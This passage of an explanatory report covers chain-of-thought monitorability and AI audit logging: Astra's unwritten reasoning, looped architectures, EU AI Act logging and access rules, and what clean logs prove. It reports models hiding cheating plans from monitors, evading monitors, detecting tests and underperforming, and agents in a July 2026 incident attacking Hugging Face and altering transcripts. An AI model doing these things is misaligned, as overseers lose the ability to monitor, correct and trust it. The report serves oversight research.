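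The institute's earlier estimate, made in limited time before Astra's release, was 30 minutes. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a separate set of tasks, including puzzles, to estimate the length of task that Astra completes half the time. That length was probably 15 to 40 minutes, but could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour, because Astra solved nearly everything in the set. The same group had earlier predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

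The exact figure is uncertain, but both sets of tasks show a large jump. If a model can do that much work without writing it down, a log might contain nothing between a hard question and its correct answer.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, connects this ability to pretraining, where a model learns to predict text. The usual measure of success at this stage is perplexity:

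perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th token, predicting from the tokens before it. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity would be 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better.

Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without writing out their steps. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation. A plausible reason is that the model has to predict each token in a single pass during pretraining, so it is rewarded for fitting more computation into that pass. If this is right, written reasoning will become less complete as models improve, even if no one intends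 it.

The link doesn't mean that the text becomes useless at a particular perplexity. Wang and colleagues describe the ability to reason without writing as an imperfect proxy for monitorability. A model that could solve a problem without writing out its steps may still write them out.

### Control over what the text contains

Wang and colleagues also studied a second proxy, controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning. A tester gives the model a real problem and a rule for its reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word or writing in capitals, then checks whether the model followed the rule.

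In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what appears in their written reasoning. It took this as good news, because a model that can't keep one word out of its reasoning probably can't keep a motive out either. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell with further training after pretraining and with longer reasoning.

That changed within six months. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, these were the shares that followed the rule, as *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes them from OpenAI's documentation:

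| Model | Reasoning that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, said that Astra's control had increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control.

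The rule is still harder to follow in longer reasoning. If Astra had a 60.9% chance of following it in each stretch of about 1,000 tokens, and the stretches were independent, it would follow the rule in ten consecutive stretches only 0.7% of the time. The UK institute's results fit this pattern. Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words.

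All of these models were following explicit instructions. The institute has no figures on how often models leave things out in ordinary use, and being able to do so isn't evidence that they tend to. Its tests also found that recent models are more often able to evade a monitor when told to try.

### Computation between two entries in the log

The limit on unwritten steps also changes if a model can use its layers more than once. In a recurrent-depth model, or looped transformer, the output of a block of layers goes back into the same block before the model writes a token:

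h₁ = B(h₀), h₂ = B(h₁), and so on

where B is the block and the h's are the successive states. Take the model with 40 layers again. If it runs the middle 20 three times, each token gets 10 + 3 × 20 + 10 = 80 layers of computation, though the model still has the weights of only 40. It can now do 40 dependent steps per token, so the calculation with 100 steps takes three passes, and the model has to write only two tokens before the answer.

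Raschka describes a small open looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs a stack of 22 layers twice. The deepest published model that *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* mentions was trained with up to 32 loops and then run with 64. Looping is attractive because it can save computing power. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less.

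In early September 2026, The Information reported, citing a person with knowledge of the work, that Astra uses recurrent depth and that models like it reveal less of their reasoning. Several safety researchers were alarmed, mostly about where this could lead if other companies took it further. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

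OpenAI has confirmed only part of this. According to Kahn, its researchers said they had limited looping to keep the reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI disputes the claim about transparency and says Astra does write out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but not intentionally. TNW (2026) notes that OpenAI has not confirmed reports that it deliberately reduced visibility to gain performance. The number of loops is unknown, and the figure of three or four in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* is an outsider's guess.

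Pachocki's figure matters more than the number of loops. An ordinary model with twice as many layers as GPT-4 would have the same limit on unwritten steps, and few people would have called that a new kind of threat. The situation would be very different with 64 loops.

It's also unclear how much looping contributed to Astra's results. OpenAI attributes the decline in monitorability mainly to greater capability. *Astra is hard to monitor* disagrees, because Astra's general ability suggested a limit of 5 to 9 minutes without written reasoning, but the institute's first estimate was 30 minutes. Contaminated test problems could explain some of that gap. Wang and colleagues found that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning, so looping remains a plausible cause, but nobody outside OpenAI can test this on Astra.

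### Penalising the reasoning

When a developer sees a model write that it plans to cheat, the obvious response is to penalise such reasoning in training. This can make the record worse. Suppose a model gets 1 point for passing a test and loses 0.5 if a monitor finds a plan to cheat in its reasoning, and suppose that honest attempts pass 60% of the time:

| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | With the penalty |
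|---|---|---|
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Cheats and doesn't mention it | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The model gains by leaving the plan out of its reasoning only when the penalty applies. Unmentioned cheating then earns the most, and someone who sees the plans disappear from the reasoning might think the cheating had stopped. The penalty works as intended only if the model can't cheat without writing the plan down, because its only options are then honesty and open cheating, and honesty earns more.

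Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives this as the reason OpenAI tries to reward results and leave the reasoning alone. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users when it released the model, mainly to avoid pressure to make the text presentable. Pachocki accepts that leaving the reasoning alone doesn't guarantee a full record, since a bad tendency that works without reasoning need not appear in the text. The rule is also getting harder to follow, because models now reason while they talk to people, use tools and work with other models, and developers have to supervise much of that text.

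Developers can also break the rule by accident. *Astra is hard to monitor* says this happened at Anthropic and suggests it as a possible reason Claude models used to have more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's models did.

Opinions differ on whether developers should always avoid supervising a model's written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by around forty researchers from rival companies and other institutions, calls the text useful but fragile and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) says that supervising the reasoning could prove to be the right choice if it makes models safer, even if it also makes the text a less reliable record.

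Training might also repair some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an experiment on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, for example because earlier training had compressed it or penalised what a monitor found. They added a stage that rewards reasoning for carrying information about the model's own output. The standard measure of this is mutual information:

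I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|C)

where C is the reasoning, Y the output and H the entropy, as in the coin example. If a model approves a particular loan in half of its runs, H(Y) is 1 bit. Reasoning that always makes the decision predictable carries the full bit, and boilerplate that reads the same either way carries none.

The extra stage made all three models easier to monitor. It needs neither labels nor a monitor, so it doesn't directly train a model to satisfy a monitor. But reasoning can predict an answer perfectly and still leave out its cause. For example, "This applicant seems reliable, so I'll approve" fully predicts the approval, even if the applicant's religion tipped the decision.

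## What logging law and investigators' access cover

After an AI system causes harm, investigators depend on the records someone kept. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires some of those records. Its logging rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants and AI used as a safety component in medical devices.

### What the AI Act requires

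*Article 12* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system once it is in use.

Article 12 specifies what a log must contain for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The log must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, any input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. It need not include inputs that led to no match, so an auditor with only this minimum couldn't find the people the system failed to recognise. Similarly, an auditor couldn't find rejected job applicants in a record that lists only those selected.

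For other high-risk systems, *Record keeping*, a guide to the Act, notes that the law doesn't specify what data to record, so companies have to work that out from the system's purpose and a risk assessment. Article 12 doesn't mention activations, logits or written reasoning. A regulator might argue that some reading of a model's internal states is relevant to identifying a risk, but the text doesn't require one. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, current logs typically cover inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. The paper considers such logs inadequate because they show too little about how people delegated and supervised the work. That problem is separate from the logs' omission of internal states.

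*Article 26* requires deployers, which use a system, to keep the logs under their control. *Article 19*, reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires the same of providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name. Both must keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.

None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August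 2030.

### What regulators can inspect

The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It has been able to enforce the rules for the most advanced ones since 2 August 2026, as it explains in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Under *Article 92*, its AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate serious risks, or to check compliance when the developer's information isn't enough.

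These powers give much more access to the model than the logging rules do. The *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request the model's weights and "access to inspect and modify the system state" while using the model. The Commission can also request all the access that the developer's employees have, if the evaluation requires it. The regulation doesn't define "system state", but an evaluator with this much access could presumably run probes and ablations. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would track the evaluation.

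National authorities, which supervise most high-risk systems, have narrower powers. *Article 74* gives them access to the documentation and the data used to train and test a system. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. The article doesn't mention weights or activations.

People investigating an incident need records from the time as well as evaluations, which show only how a model behaves now. The July 2026 amendment lets the AI Office order some companies to retain data, but an order can't recover what they have already deleted. *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models published at artificialintelligenceact.eu, warns that information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a developer becomes aware of an incident.

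### How much a clean log proves

Suppose a company runs a system on 10,000 cases and finds no failures in the log. If the system fails with probability p in each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean log, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

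When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

For 10,000 cases, the limit is 0.03%. If the true rate were higher, a clean log would occur less than 5% of the time. This "rule of three" also gives the limit of about 0.3% for an answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples.

At a failure rate of 0.03%, a system that handles a million similar cases a day would fail about 300 times a day, but it could still produce a log of 10,000 cases with no failures.

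The rule also assumes that the reader would recognise every failure. If a reader notices only a share d of them, each case produces a noticed failure with probability p × d, and the limit on p rises to 3/(n × d). If the failures look like correct decisions, as when a hiring model rejects a qualified applicant, d is zero and a log with no noticed failures sets no limit on p.

The same reasoning applies when a model recognises some tests and behaves well in those. Only the tests it doesn't recognise then count towards n. These invented cases show how quickly the limit weakens:

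| What is true of the 10,000 clean cases | Limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Independent, typical of real use, every failure noticeable | 0.03% |
| The reader notices one failure in five | 0.15% |
| The model recognises 90% of them as tests | 0.3% |
| 100 different cases, each repeated 100 times with identical results | 3% |
| The model recognises all of them as tests | None |

The rule does not cover kinds of case that are missing from the log. For the model organism that poisoned only fish recipes, a clean log of 10,000 recipes without fish would correctly put the failure rate on these recipes below 0.03%, but the failure rate on fish recipes could still be 100%. Extending the log to a million recipes without fish would lower the limit to 0.0003% but provide no information about the failure rate on fish recipes.

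The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) uses the term "external validity" to mean that test results are a suitable guide to behaviour outside the test. It suggests that developers document how their test conditions differ from real use. But documenting a difference doesn't show how much it matters, so someone still has to test the missing cases or examine the model. The code also counts it as deception if a model detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms.

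### Storing internal states or recomputing them

A log could also store the model's internal states. For a model with 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, at two bytes per number, each token requires

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes

or about 1.3 MB. A conversation of 10,000 tokens would take up 13 GB, compared with about 40 KB for the tokens themselves at four bytes each. A service that processed a billion tokens a day would add 1.3 petabytes daily, and it would have to keep each day's data for six months if the logging rules applied. This counts only the state after each layer. The intermediate results inside each layer would take up more.

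Storing only the scores of 100 probes would take 200 bytes per token, compared with 16 KB for one layer's states. But an investigator may need to ask something that none of those probes covers.

Nobody usually needs to store the states, because the model's weights and the exact tokens determine them. An investigator can recompute the states at every position by running the whole recorded conversation through the same model. This takes only a single pass, because each position in a standard language model depends only on the tokens up to that point. The random choices in the original conversation don't matter, since the record already contains the chosen tokens.

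Llama 3.3 70B, the model used for several of the planted objectives described earlier, has the dimensions used above. Its weights take up about 140 GB, as much as the states from eleven conversations of 10,000 tokens. A developer needs to store the weights only once for each version of the model.

To make this work, someone has to keep

- the exact weights, including any later fine-tuning, and the software settings that affect the computation;
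- everything the model received, including the system prompt, images, retrieved documents and tool results;
- everything it wrote, including the full reasoning and not just a summary;
- any point at which the software shortened or replaced earlier text.

A log that follows OpenTelemetry's defaults is insufficient because it leaves out the messages. The AI Act's six-month rule covers logs, so it doesn't require anyone to keep the weights. The necessary material may also be split between organizations. An employer that rents a model over the internet may hold the job applications and the decisions, while the model's developer holds the weights and the full reasoning.

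Recomputed states may not match the originals exactly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In one common 16-bit format, adding 1 to 256 gives 256, because the format can't represent 257. Adding 1 twice therefore leaves 256 unchanged, but adding the two 1s first and then adding that 2 to 256 gives 258. The order can change with the hardware or with the number of requests the computer processes together.

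These differences are usually small, and replaying the recorded tokens prevents them from changing the text. They can matter more in models that send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, since a tiny difference can change which subnetworks the model uses. A finding that depends on the rounding is not reliable, so an investigator can check for this by repeating the calculation on different hardware.

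Keeping the full context also creates a privacy risk, because anyone with the conversation and the weights can recompute the states and look for personal information that the model never stated.

### The evidence from the July 2026 incident

The inquiry into the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face shows what investigators can do with a large record and limited access to the model. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and describe their evidence in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

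The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that sent each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. This check was possible only because the messages and transcripts were separate records.

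Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They found errors in its analysis and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though every alteration they detected was small.

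The investigators could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution after the model had attacked another company, but it meant that the investigators couldn't test whether the model would behave differently in other circumstances, or recompute its activations.

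METR had described the access it wanted in late July, shortly before the inquiry began. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the main requests, which can be compared with what the investigators received:

| Access METR asked for | What the inquiry had |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
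| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the inquiry's scope |

METR also suggested retraining models without parts of the data to see which parts had caused the behaviour. The Decoder's list doesn't include activations, although anyone able to run a model with access to its weights could compute them.

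### The dispute over auditors' access

In 2024, before this incident, Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss faults. With access to the weights, auditors can search more efficiently for inputs that cause failures, fine-tune the model to reveal hidden abilities, and examine its internal computation. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see information about how developers had trained and tested the model.

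Later experiments support parts of this. Karvonen and Marks needed access to the weights to reduce bias in hiring models, but in the audits of planted objectives, access to the training data seems to have helped most. So the evidence for giving investigators training data is stronger than the evidence for giving them activations alone.

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards, and details of its design and training are valuable trade secrets. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues for outside evaluations that examine a model's internals, and discusses technical safeguards for doing so remotely. For example, auditors could send their probes to the developer's servers and receive only the results, so the weights would never leave the company. Something would have to prevent the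 developer from altering the results, because otherwise the auditors would be relying on the company they were checking.

Confidentiality also limits what the public can verify. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the METR report and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR states that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also acknowledges that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators. The Commission depends less on developers' goodwill because it can fine those that refuse access, but its experts must also keep business secrets confidential.

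Another objection is that the tools for reading activations are too immature to justify the risk. Natural language autoencoders often invent details, and a probe can detect the layout of a prompt instead of the property it was meant to find. These are good reasons not to penalise a company based on an internal reading alone, but weaker reasons to withhold access, since auditors can also use the weights for tests that don't depend on interpreting activations, such as fine-tuning. If the developer keeps the weights and the full context, investigators can re-examine the incident later with better tools.
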